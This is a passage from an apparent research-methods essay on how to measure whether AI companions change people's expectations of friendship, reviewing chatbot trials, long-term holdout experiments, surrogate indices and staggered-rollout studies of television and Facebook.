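| Norms | What people expect of friends, what they think most people expect, and a rating of the same invented friend |
| Other outcomes | Mood, loneliness measured with several questions, and time with others in person, in every wave |
| Exposure | Frequency, purpose, content, product version and dates |
| Life events | A fixed list, with the month of each event |
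| Partners and friends | A partner and two close friends, whom the participant names in the first wave and researchers survey separately |

The sample size is based on the assumptions that a quarter of participants start having regular personal conversations with AI during the study, that participants' first and last answers correlate at 0.6, and that 60% of participants stay to the end. The remaining 2,700 would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.10 between people who start and those who don't. If only 37% stayed, as in the Character.AI study, researchers would need to recruit about 7,200.

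Researchers could check self-reported time with others by asking a smaller group to carry a device that records short snatches of sound at random times. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Valeria Pfeifer combined 22 studies that used such recorders and found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year from 2005 to 2019. Conversation was therefore declining before AI companions became common, so a fall among users means little without a comparison with non-users.

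Surveying partners and friends who don't use companions themselves would show whether their expectations rise after someone close to them starts using one. Researchers would have to allow for couples being alike to begin with. *Spousal concordance and interdependence in depression among older adults* reports that husbands' and wives' usual levels of depression correlated at between 0.31 and 0.52 in China, the United States and England. Once the study's researchers removed this stable similarity, a change in one spouse barely predicted a later change in the other, with coefficients of 0.03 or less in China and the United States and at most 0.06 in England. The American effects became larger and statistically significant when the researchers used a different method of filling in missing answers, so dropout matters here too.

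If expectations pass between partners that weakly, detecting an effect of 0.06 between two waves would take about 2,200 couples, and detecting one of 0.03 would take about 8,700. A panel of 4,500 people might include 1,000 couples willing to take part, which would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.09 between any two waves, and somewhat smaller effects by combining all eleven waves.

Researchers should keep surveying the friends whom participants named in the first wave, even if the friendship ends. If they surveyed only the friends named in each new wave, they would lose those who had drifted away, perhaps because one friend had come to expect too much of the other.

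## Running experiments, from a few weeks to several years

Panels can't rule out a cause that nobody recorded, such as a bereavement. A randomised experiment can, because chance decides who gets the companion, so bereavement and other unrecorded characteristics are about equally common in both groups. But the best-known experiments on AI companions have lasted three or four weeks, while a cultural effect may take years.

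### What the short trials found

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants talked to their chatbot four times a week about a personal problem, such as whether to end a friendship. All three chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One had instructions to affirm the user's views, one had any affirming language removed from its replies, and one pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

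In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people either to chat with Replika, a product made for companionship, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that researchers at MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were split into nine groups, one for each combination of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or whatever they liked).

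| | People | Length | Group without AI | Result for social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Yes, but surveyed only at the start and end | Lower satisfaction with the affirming chatbot than the neutral one (d = 0.20), same time spent with others |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Yes, playing word games | No significant overall effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | No | Small differences between versions of the chatbot |

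Ibrahim and colleagues chose four primary outcomes in advance. Three did not differ significantly between the affirming and neutral groups: how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The fourth, how strongly people preferred to take their problems to friends and family, did differ significantly. People still had this preference, but it was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the affirming group (d = 0.19).

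Satisfaction with real-life interactions was an exploratory outcome. The researchers registered in advance that they would measure it, but they didn't base a main hypothesis on it. Trials often have many such outcomes. If a trial had ten independent outcomes and the chatbot affected none of them, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one was significant at the usual 5% level. So the lower satisfaction is a good reason to run another trial with satisfaction as a primary outcome, but it isn't yet a firm finding.

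It also compares two chatbots, so it can't show whether using AI at all made people less satisfied. If people without AI would have rated their satisfaction at 5.70, the affirming chatbot lowered it. If they would have rated it at 5.50, the affirming chatbot had almost no effect and the neutral one raised it. A comparison with the no-AI group could have settled this, but the researchers asked about satisfaction in surveys during the trial, which that group didn't take. The article's main text doesn't compare that group with the others on any outcome.

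Guingrich and Graziano did make that comparison, and found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with only about 90 people in each group, comparing final scores gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.41, twice the difference in satisfaction. Adjusting for people's first answers would lower the detectable difference to about 0.25 if first and last answers correlated at 0.8. The study is good evidence against a large effect within three weeks but weak evidence against a small one.

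They also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships. Nobody assigned people to see it that way, so this is a correlation. Participants rated the impact from 1 (harmful) to 7 (helpful), but the researchers used only the distance from the neutral point, 4, so a 1 counted the same as a 7.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time socialising. Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since the trial had no group without AI. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, but they chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may talk for longer. Participants assigned to voice did slightly better than those assigned to text, with differences in loneliness of about d = 0.05. That comparison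 is also imperfect because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which was higher with voice. A future trial could fix this by randomly assigning people to 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day.

The total exposure was also small. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes a day would exceed that total in four days.

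### Do small doses add up?

A large experiment on political persuasion suggests that researchers can't estimate the effect of a year of conversations by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

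The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. But the researchers measured the second effect right after the conversation, so some of it may have faded later.

One reason for the gap is that people rarely heard the covert arguments. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. The effect of 0.034 is an average over the whole group, including those people. Researchers can estimate the effect on the people who were exposed by dividing 0.034 by the increase in the share exposed, here 51 percentage points (0.51). That gives about 0.07, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

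People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for the arguments heard them 2.4 times as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views changed no more. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over the eight weeks.

Fading may be part of the explanation. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, which shifted their views by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the shift was 0.101, so about 60% had survived, or 84% a week if it faded steadily. When each week adds an effect w and a share r of the existing effect survives to the next week, the total approaches a ceiling:

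total = w / (1 − r)

If each week adds 0.02 and 84% of the accumulated change survives to the next week, the total is 0.09 after eight weeks and never exceeds 0.125. With no fading, it would be 0.16 after eight weeks and more than 1 after a year. So the long-run effect depends at least as much on how quickly each change fades as on its size, and a trial that measures people only once, at the end, can't show how quickly changes fade. Researchers should survey participants again a month or more after the trial.

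The result may not carry over to companions. Political arguments were rare in these conversations, while a companion that tends to agree may do so in most conversations about personal problems. People may also resist arguments against their own views more than they resist sympathy. And an entrenched norm can persist after the chatbot's effect has worn off. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift towards asking AI for advice appeared early and persisted, while participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot. Three weeks is too short to tell which pattern would hold over a longer period.

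### Separating learned change from the immediate effect

While people are using a feature, it is hard to distinguish what they have learned from how it is affecting them at that moment. Someone who received a kind message from a companion this morning may rate their friends differently this afternoon, and the difference could be gone in a week.

Google had a similar problem with search advertisements. It wanted to know whether seeing more ads teaches people to ignore them, but people who see more ads also have more ads to click on. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that statistical adjustment failed because the learned effect was much smaller than the immediate effect, which kept changing with the season and with other product updates. They instead ended the experiment with a post-period, in which both groups get the same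 product. Any remaining gap must come from what the groups experienced earlier.

A company could use the same method to test whether unprompted messages from a companion make people expect more contact from their friends. All the numbers here are invented. The company recruits 4,000 new adult users, randomly splits them into two equal groups, and asks them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that a good friend gets in touch every day.

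1. **Pre-period.** For two weeks, neither group gets unprompted messages. Both groups rate the statement at 4.00, so the random assignment has worked.
2. **Treatment.** For six months, group A gets one unprompted message a day and group B gets none. At the end, group A's average is 4.30 and group B's is 4.05, a gap of 0.25 points.
3. **Post-period.** Both groups get one message a day. Two weeks later the averages are 4.22 and 4.07, a gap of 0.15 points.

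The learned change is 0.15 points, and the other 0.10 came from receiving messages at the time. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the margin of error is about 0.06, so the learned change is unlikely to be due to chance.

The company could also have switched the messages off for both groups, but group A might then miss them, and the survey would partly measure disappointment. Switching them on for both has a smaller drawback. Group B starts to learn too and the gap slowly closes, so the post-period survey should come early. It should also include people who have stopped using the product. If the messages drove away everyone who disliked them, those left in group A would be people who were unusually fond of daily contact from the beginning.

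The post-period gives no results until the treatment is over, so Google added a second experiment that picked a new random set of users each day and showed them the changed ads for that day only. Both groups saw the changed ads that day, so a difference in their behavior reflected the long-term group's earlier exposure. This design would work for unprompted messages, since a company can send one to someone who has never received one. It wouldn't work for memory, because a companion needs weeks of conversation to store much about a user.

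*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) reports that users' willingness to click on ads moved towards a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly. According to its abstract, Google used the results to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages. So the method can detect learned changes that are important enough to act on. But Google can observe clicks every day, whereas measuring what people expect of their friends requires a survey.

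### Holding a feature back for years

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that a company keeps off a feature, sometimes for years, while everyone else receives it. Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users almost free of advertising since 2013. It assigns people to the group at random when they sign up and doesn't tell them. In 2022, when Facebook had 2.9 billion users, the group included about 14 million people.

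*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 53,166 Facebook users from inside and outside the group that saw no ads. Each person was offered money, between $5 and $100 in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month, and a few of the offers, chosen at random, were real. The median user without ads wanted $31.95 and the median user with ads wanted $31.04, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 or more.

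This study's design is useful for research on norms because random assignment let the researchers ask their question nine years after the experiment began in 2013. Similarly, if a chatbot company started a holdout in 2027, a researcher in 2035 could use it to study an expectation that nobody had thought to measure when it began. A holdout is therefore one of the few partial remedies for a missing baseline.

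The survey included only people who had used Facebook in the past month, a weakness that a study of companions should avoid. If ads had driven away the people who hated them most, the remaining users would look content. An experiment at Pandora, an American music service, showed that ads can drive users away.

Pandora gave nine groups of listeners different numbers of ads for 21 months from June 2014. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed almost 35 million listeners in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. By the end, the group with the most ads had 2% fewer weekly listeners than the control group. The effect on listening grew for 12 to 15 months before levelling off, and was about three times as large as an estimate from the first month or two would have been.

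Not every outcome moves at that speed. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, about a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, found that listening took over a year to stabilise but paid subscriptions took less than six months. Multiplying the results of a three-week companion trial by three would be wrong, because nobody knows how quickly expectations of friends respond, or even whether the effect would grow.

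Some effects shrink or reverse over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Facebook kept one group of users on a feed with fewer checks on the quality of posts. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. At Pinterest, an image-sharing site, the effect of a new notification badge on daily use fell from 7% to 2.5%.

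The experts thought complete reversals were rare and that published cases make them seem more common than they are. But their experience is mostly with activity and revenue, so it provides little evidence about how norms change.

Holdouts are large enough to detect very small effects. Suppose a chatbot company with 100 million users sent no unprompted messages to 0.5% of them, and 5% of that group answered a survey. That would give 25,000 answers. With ten times as many from other users, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.02, the yearly drift in the earlier example. But they would have to check that the messages didn't affect who answered, since that could easily produce a false gap of that size.

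Rival products are a bigger problem for experiments on companions than for experiments on Facebook. Many companion users talk to more than one chatbot, and people in the holdout could get unprompted messages from another company's product. If half of them did, the measured gap between the groups would be about half the true effect, and detecting it would take about four times as many people. Randomizing individuals also misses any effect on users' friends.

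A company that adds memory to its AI companion in 2027 will probably have rebuilt the feature several times by 2032, so a five-year holdout measures the combined effect of all those versions. It can show whether the feature changed people's expectations, but not which version did. Researchers can run shorter experiments on particular versions alongside the holdout.

Companies also control who sees the results. Goli and colleagues published their results under an agreement not to discuss the implications for Pandora's policies, and five of the seven researchers on the Facebook study worked for its owner, Meta, at the time. Neither fact shows that the results are wrong, but a company has less reason to publish holdout results that show harm, so it should commit to publishing before it knows the results.

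### Predicting the long run from the short run

When waiting is impractical, researchers can use a surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from several short-term measurements. The economist Susan Athey and three colleagues developed the method. Researchers first fit a model that predicts the outcome from the early measurements, using data that include both. They then apply the model to everybody in a short experiment and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

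Suppose an older panel study showed that people whose satisfaction with their social life was one point lower had, on average, 0.3 fewer close friends five years later. Suppose also that a three-week trial finds that an AI companion lowers satisfaction by 0.19 points. The predicted effect is 0.3 × 0.19, or about 0.06 fewer close friends per person, which is about one fewer for every 18 people.

The prediction is right only if two assumptions hold, in addition to the usual one that the link in the older data is not the result of confounding:

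- **Full mediation.** The companion affects the number of friends only through the short-term measurements, which here means only through satisfaction.
- **Transportability.** The link between satisfaction and later friendships is the same among people in the trial as it was in the older data.

The method has done fairly well in ordinary product tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one that studied Character.AI) used the first 14 days of each Netflix test to predict its result after 63 days. The tests compared 1,098 versions of the recommendation system with the existing one. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, and no change recommended on the basis of the predictions turned out to be significantly harmful.

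The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The researchers also reported that 79% of the changes the method identified as improvements were real improvements, and that it found 65% of all the real ones.

The test was also easy. The outcome was an average over all 63 days, and the 14 days used to predict it made up more than a fifth of that period. Both measurements were of the same behaviour and fell within about two months. Predicting friendships in 2035 from a survey in 2027 would mean using opinions to predict behaviour eight years later.

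Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogate indices seem to work well only for experiments similar to those that produced them. The simplest kind uses the short-term effect on an outcome to predict the long-term effect on the same outcome, and it can do badly when a company launches a new product. A permanent change breaks the full-mediation assumption, because the change keeps affecting people after the short-term measurements end. The experts also warned that the margins of error are often too narrow because they ignore the chance that the assumptions are wrong. They concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

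These problems are all worse for a new cultural outcome. Full mediation is implausible because a norm affects a person partly through other people's behavior. A woman's friendships in 2035 will depend partly on whether her friends have come to expect quick replies, which her answers about herself in 2027 can't capture. She will also probably have kept using the companion for those eight years, so the effect of the first three weeks is a small part of the total.

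Transportability is also doubtful. In data from before AI companions, people who were dissatisfied with their friends may often have been depressed or have recently moved house, which might lead to fewer friendships regardless of how they felt about their friends. Someone who is dissatisfied because a chatbot is more attentive might drift away from friends, or might manage well with a few.

Researchers can't yet check a surrogate index for AI companions against long-term outcomes, because nobody has followed companion users for ten years. They need at least one long holdout to find out whether the short-term measurements predict those outcomes. Until then, the index is useful mainly for deciding which features to test in a long experiment, and researchers shouldn't publish its output as a forecast of what will happen to friendship.

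### Consent, minors and people who are attached

Companies run thousands of experiments on their users without asking them individually. Withholding a new feature from some users seems relatively harmless, because they keep the product as it was. Adding a feature that might increase dependence is riskier and calls for explicit consent. Researchers also need consent to link private conversations to survey answers.

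Telling participants the exact hypothesis would spoil the experiment, because people who know that researchers expect them to become impatient with their friends may answer accordingly. A reasonable compromise is to describe the range of possible effects beforehand and explain the details afterwards. Participants in the persuasion experiment knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content, but their chatbot didn't tell them when it was trying to persuade them.

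Researchers also need to choose topics carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement matters most there. It could also do harm there, so a longer trial should exclude people in crisis and give someone independent the power to stop it.

The trials provide little evidence about teenagers, whose ideas about friendship are probably still forming. Guingrich and Graziano's youngest participant was 18, and Ibrahim and colleagues recruited only adults. Assigning a 14-year-old to months of conversation with an affirming chatbot would be hard to justify, but reducing exposure is easier to defend. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a companion and, if they and their parents agree, turn off its unprompted messages for a random half. The result would apply only to families who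 agree to take part.

The end of an experiment can be its most harmful part, because some participants may have become attached to the chatbot. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot, and found an average of only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after a week. People who have had a companion for years could be far more dependent. A long trial should measure dependence regularly, tell participants the end date at the start, and let them keep the companion and its memories if they want to.

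Assigning people when they first sign up, as Facebook did, avoids taking the feature away from anyone. The results then apply only to new users, not to people who are already attached. Deliberately withdrawing a feature from attached users would usually be unethical, but companies sometimes do so for their own reasons, as Replika's maker did in 2023, and researchers can study what happens.

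## How the staggered arrival of television, the internet and Facebook was used to measure cultural change

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes some people's exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The most useful kind for studying cultural change is a staggered rollout, in which a technology reaches different places at different times. Exposure lasts for years instead of weeks, and whole communities get the technology at once, so comparing communities also captures its effects on people who don't use it.

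Suppose cable television reaches town A in 2002, town B in 2004 and town C in 2006. In 2003, researchers can compare how attitudes have changed in A since 2001 with how they have changed in B and C, which don't have cable yet. In 2005, they can make the same comparison between B and C. Each comparison is the difference-in-differences calculation from the two-region example, and repeating it protects against coincidence. If a factory closed in town A in 2002, attitudes there might change just as cable arrived, but something similar would have to happen in town B two years later to produce the same pattern.

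Researchers usually combine these comparisons in one regression:

Yₚₜ = aₚ + bₜ + βDₚₜ + eₚₜ

Y is the average answer in place p in year t. The constant aₚ for each place accounts for lasting differences, such as one town being more religious than another. The constant bₜ for each year accounts for changes that happen everywhere. D is 1 if the place has the technology in that year and 0 if it doesn't, and e is again the unexplained variation. The coefficient β is the estimated effect. Economists call this model two-way fixed effects, after its two sets of constants.

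As with the two regions, the estimate is right only if all the places would have changed by the same amount without the technology. Economists call this assumption parallel trends.

### The event-study plot

A single β doesn't show how an effect develops over time, so researchers also estimate a version that replaces βD with a separate coefficient βₖ for each year before and after arrival, where k is the number of years since the technology arrived. The year just before arrival, k = −1, is the baseline, so every other coefficient measures how much the gap between the place and its comparison places differs from the gap in that year.

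An event-study plot shows these coefficients in time order. If parallel trends holds, the points before the arrival date should be close to zero. If the technology has an effect, the points after that date should move away from zero, either in one jump or gradually.

The left half of the plot is the standard check for trends that began before cable arrived. If attitudes in the towns that got cable first were already changing faster five years before, cable can't have caused that part of the change. But a flat left half is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons.

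A trend can be too small to detect before cable arrives and still be large enough to matter afterwards. Suppose attitudes in the early towns rise by 0.02 standard deviations a year for reasons unrelated to cable, and each point on the plot has a margin of error of 0.07. The points for the three years before the baseline would be −0.02, −0.04 and −0.06, none of them distinguishable from zero. By k = 3, four years after the baseline, the same trend would have reached 0.08, which is statistically significant and would look like an effect of cable. Slow cultural effects are likely to be about this size, so checking for a trend before arrival is especially unreliable when studying them.

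The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed a partial remedy in 2023. Researchers calculate how far the places could have drifted apart after arrival before the result would disappear, instead of asking whether earlier trends differ significantly from zero. The result is fragile if a drift no larger than the one they may have missed earlier would erase it.

The other reason is that the check covers only the years before arrival, so it can't detect another change that came at the same time. If a new road brought both cable and commuters to a town in the same month, the plot would still be flat before that month.

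### Why the standard estimate misleads when effects grow

In 2021 the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the β from the standard regression is a weighted average of every possible two-group comparison in the data. Some of those comparisons are between places that are just getting the technology and places that already have it. This causes no bias if the effect appears at once and then stays the same. If the effect is still growing in the places that already have the technology, the regression subtracts that growth as if it were part of the background trend.

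An invented example with two equal groups of towns shows how much this can matter. Without cable, 40% of people in every town would agree with some statement every year. Cable raises agreement by 2 points in its first year and by 6 points in its second.

| | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early towns (cable from 2002) | 40% | 42% | 46% |
| Late towns (cable from 2003) | 40% | 40% | 42% |

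Between 2001 and 2002, only the early towns get cable, and the comparison correctly gives (42 − 40) − (40 − 40) = 2 points. Between 2002 and 2003, the late towns get cable and the early towns serve as the comparison group. That gives (42 − 40) − (46 − 42) = −2 points, because agreement in the early towns is still rising. The regression gives these two comparisons equal weight here, so its estimate is 0, even though cable raised agreement in every town.

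Adding a third group of towns that never get cable only partly solves the problem. If agreement in those towns stays at 40%, the regression's estimate rises to 2 points, still below the true average of 3.3. The true effects are 2 and 6 points in the early towns and 2 in the late ones.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a method in 2021 that leaves out the misleading comparisons. It estimates a separate effect for each group of places (all those reached in the same year) in each later year. For each one, researchers take the change in that group since the year before the technology arrived, and subtract the change over the same period in places that still don't have it. In the example with three groups:

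- early towns in 2002: (42 − 40) − (40 − 40) = 2 points
- early towns in 2003: (46 − 40) − (40 − 40) = 6 points
- late towns in 2003: (42 − 40) − (40 − 40) = 2 points

Researchers then average these effects to suit their question. Averaging by time since arrival gives 2 points after one year and 6 after two, which shows the effect growing.

The method is somewhat less precise because it uses fewer comparisons. It also gives no estimate for a year in which every place already has the technology, so without the third group it could not estimate an effect for 2003. This is a limit of the data, and the standard regression hides it by producing an estimate anyway.

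A slow cultural effect grows by definition, so anyone looking for one should use this method or one of the similar ones that economists developed at about the same time. The standard estimate is too small when an effect grows and too large when it fades.

### Cable television in rural India

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) used a survey of 2,700 households, each with a member aged 50 or over, in 180 villages and urban neighbourhoods. Interviewers questioned the women in every household in 2001, 2002 and 2003. During those years cable television reached 21 of the 180 places for the first time, usually because a local entrepreneur bought a satellite dish and charged neighbours for a connection. The most popular programmes showed wealthy urban families, in which women often had jobs and controlled money.

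The regression was the one above, with a separate constant for each woman, so it compared the change in a woman's answers when cable arrived with the change in other women's answers in the same year.

One outcome was the number of situations, out of six, in which a woman thought a husband was justified in beating his wife, such as when she cooks badly. The average was 1.6 in the working paper. In the version published in a journal in 2009, cable reduced it by about 0.16, or a tenth. Women also reported more say in their households. For example, the share who helped decide on major purchases rose by 8 percentage points. Jensen and Oster also found a weaker preference for sons, lower fertility and more young girls in school.

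Interviewers found these changes when the villages had had cable for an average of only six or seven months. In villages that got cable between the first and second surveys, attitudes changed that year and then more slowly. In villages that got it a year later, attitudes stayed the same in the first year and changed in the second. One would expect this pattern if cable caused the change, but three surveys allow only a one-year check for earlier trends.

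Entrepreneurs tended to bring cable first to richer and more densely populated villages, where attitudes might have been changing anyway. Jensen and Oster controlled for income and education, and found that villages where attitudes changed most between 2001 and 2002 were no more likely than others to get cable in 2003. They also report that leaving out villages that had cable from the beginning made little difference to their estimates, which is reassuring given Goodman-Bacon's later result.

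Some women may have learned from television which answer would impress an interviewer. Jensen and Oster point to fertility and school enrolment as evidence that behaviour changed too. But a change in the answers people think are respectable interests norms researchers on its own, because it suggests that people's beliefs about what others approve of have shifted.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2014), in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, reanalysed the data for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), a non-profit that funds such replications. They published a revised version as *All You Need is Cable TV?* (2018). Using the original data and code, they reproduced most of the results but raised three serious objections.

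The first concerns what the interviewers asked. Jensen and Oster had described one of the six situations as the wife's family failing to give expected money or jewellery. The interviewers had instead asked about a wife who took household money for herself, because a suspected dowry murder was in the news. In Tamil Nadu, about 80% of women thought beating was justified in that situation, compared with 3.1% in a national survey that asked the original question. Cable had one of its clearest effects on this item. Without this item, the reduction in the number of situations in which women accepted beating shrinks to 0.11 and is only marginally significant. Whether a woman rejected beating in every situation did not change.

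Second, cable had almost no effect on women with no education, who made up 54% of the sample. The number of situations fell by only 0.06 among them, compared with 0.32 among educated women. Yet many uneducated women did watch television. Iversen and Palmer-Jones report that about 57% of them watched at least once a week in places with cable, compared with 19% in places without it, a larger difference than among educated women.

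Their third objection is that 21 villages are too few. The number of places matters more than the number of people, because people in the same village share news, prices and harvests. The 21 villages contain 315 households, 15 in each. If answers within a village correlate at 0.1, those 315 provide about as much information as 131 unrelated ones (315 / (1 + 14 × 0.1)). A simple comparison with the other 159 places would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.26. Following the same women over time raises that chance, but the study was still unlikely to detect a small effect. When statistical power is low, estimates that reach significance also tend to be too large.

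Jensen and Oster replied that there were 18 reasonable ways to build the index of attitudes to violence, and that the effect lost statistical significance in only one. The economist Berk Özler quoted this reply in a World Bank blog post, *How scientific are scientific replications?*, and agreed with it. He objected that Iversen and Palmer-Jones had run 54 subgroup tests without correcting for the number of tests, which makes some false positives almost certain. Staff at 3ie answered on the same blog that they didn't regard the replication as proving or disproving the original study.

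Özler is right that researchers can make almost any result disappear by trying enough variations. But his objection doesn't weaken the point about education much, since a difference between women with and without schooling is an obvious one to look for, and Jensen and Oster themselves found larger effects among the better educated. It also doesn't address the point about 21 villages. The evidence that women's say in the household increased is fairly strong, because it holds under most of the changes the replicators made. The evidence on violence depends on how one counts, and the size of both effects is uncertain.

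### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

A much larger test comes from Brazil, where the television network Globo began broadcasting in 1965 and soon dominated the production of *novelas*, the evening soap operas that most Brazilians watched. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea studied whether the small families in these shows led women to have fewer children. They coded 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999 and found that 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. In 1970, the average Brazilian woman was on course to have almost six children.

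An earlier version of the study, by La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), describes the data in detail. Globo supplied the location, range and starting year of each of its transmitters, so the researchers could work out when each of about 3,500 areas first received the signal. Coverage grew from 4 areas in 1970 to around 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Birth data came from the national census.

*Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), a Conversable Economist blog post that quotes the published article, reports that access to the Globo television network lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. This is about the same effect as 1.6 more years of education, and it accounts for about 7% of the fall in Brazilian fertility. The effect was strongest among women with little education or money, the opposite of the pattern in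 India. Women aged 25 to 44 had fewer children, while the effect on younger women was not significant, so television seems to have led women to stop having children earlier rather than start later.

The government awarded broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which had little to do with family size. But Globo reached the most developed areas first, where women already had fewer children. It is therefore important that the event-study plot, which covers the ten years before and after Globo's arrival, shows no decline in births beforehand. Births fall immediately after Globo arrives and stay lower. La Ferrara and colleagues also ran two placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Globo's future arrival didn't predict current births in an area, and neither did its presence in neighbouring areas.

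The speed of the fall in births is a little suspicious, because a decision to have no more children can't affect births for nine months. With yearly data, it is hard to tell whether the fall began before nine months had passed. But the standard regression works well for an effect that appears quickly and stays level.

Television could have reduced births for reasons unrelated to the novelas, for example by giving couples something else to do in the evening. The researchers therefore looked for evidence that the content mattered.

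They first took the 20 most common names among children born in 1994 in each of 366 areas and checked whether any matched the names of the main characters in that year's novelas. At least one did in 33% of areas that received Globo and 8.5% of areas that didn't. Names in novelas tend to be unusual, so a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Only 47 of the areas had no signal, so the 8.5% is just 4 areas. The true share could easily be anywhere from 3% to 20%, though even 20% is well below 33%. The areas still without Globo in 1994 must also have been unusual, but controlling for characteristics such as wealth and education left the gap almost unchanged.

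The names show that novelas influenced what parents called their children, but not that they influenced how many children parents had. The researchers offer two further pieces of evidence on family size.

Brazil's second-largest network, SBT, relied on programmes imported from Mexico and the United States, and its arrival had no significant effect on births. This fits the idea that viewers respond to characters who resemble them, but SBT's far smaller audience could explain the result just as well.

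Changes in the novelas' content provide more convincing evidence. The effect of Globo was larger for women within about four years of a leading character's age, and in years after a novela in which the heroine rose in society. These features varied from year to year, so a steady trend such as rising education couldn't easily have produced the pattern. This method requires a dated record of content, which La Ferrara and colleagues had to reconstruct decades later from plot summaries.

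The census did not record attitudes, so the study measures a change in behaviour but does not show whether women had come to see small families as normal or had only decided they wanted a small family themselves.

### Facebook at American colleges

Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when it opened to the public. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) linked the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges to 17 consecutive rounds of the National College Health Assessment, a large survey of students' health that began before Facebook existed. Most students joined soon after Facebook arrived, so each college went quickly from no exposure to heavy exposure.

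Facebook increased an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers equate this to a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%, and to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The effect grew over the roughly two and a half years of data. The researchers also estimate that Facebook accounts for 24% of the rise in severe depression among students over two decades, but this estimate deserves much less weight because it assumes that the effect of a simple site in 2005 applies to everything that followed.

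The study also comes closer than any of the other research here to measuring a norm. After Facebook arrived, students changed their estimates of how much their fellow students drank but not of how much they used other drugs, which fits the kind of photographs and comments that people posted on Facebook then. Beliefs like these about what most people do are called descriptive norms. The survey happened to ask for these estimates because health researchers were already interested in how students misjudge one another's drinking.

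In *thefacebook and mental health trends*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Dean Eckles takes the study seriously but doubts that it gives strong evidence of an effect. Eckles, who has previously worked for Facebook, is mainly concerned about which colleges are being compared. To protect colleges' privacy, the organisation that runs the survey didn't let the researchers use exact dates, so they could only sort colleges into four groups by the semester Facebook arrived. The first group consists largely of elite universities such as Harvard and Duke, and the last includes many community colleges.

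Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook, by about as much as the estimated effect. Difference-in-differences allows for such a gap, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same number of points without Facebook, and Eckles argues that this is unlikely for groups this different. Suppose that 20% of students at the elite universities and 15% at the community colleges are depressed, and that some unrelated cause raises both figures by a fifth, to 24% and 18%. The method would then give an estimated effect of 1 point even if Facebook had no effect.

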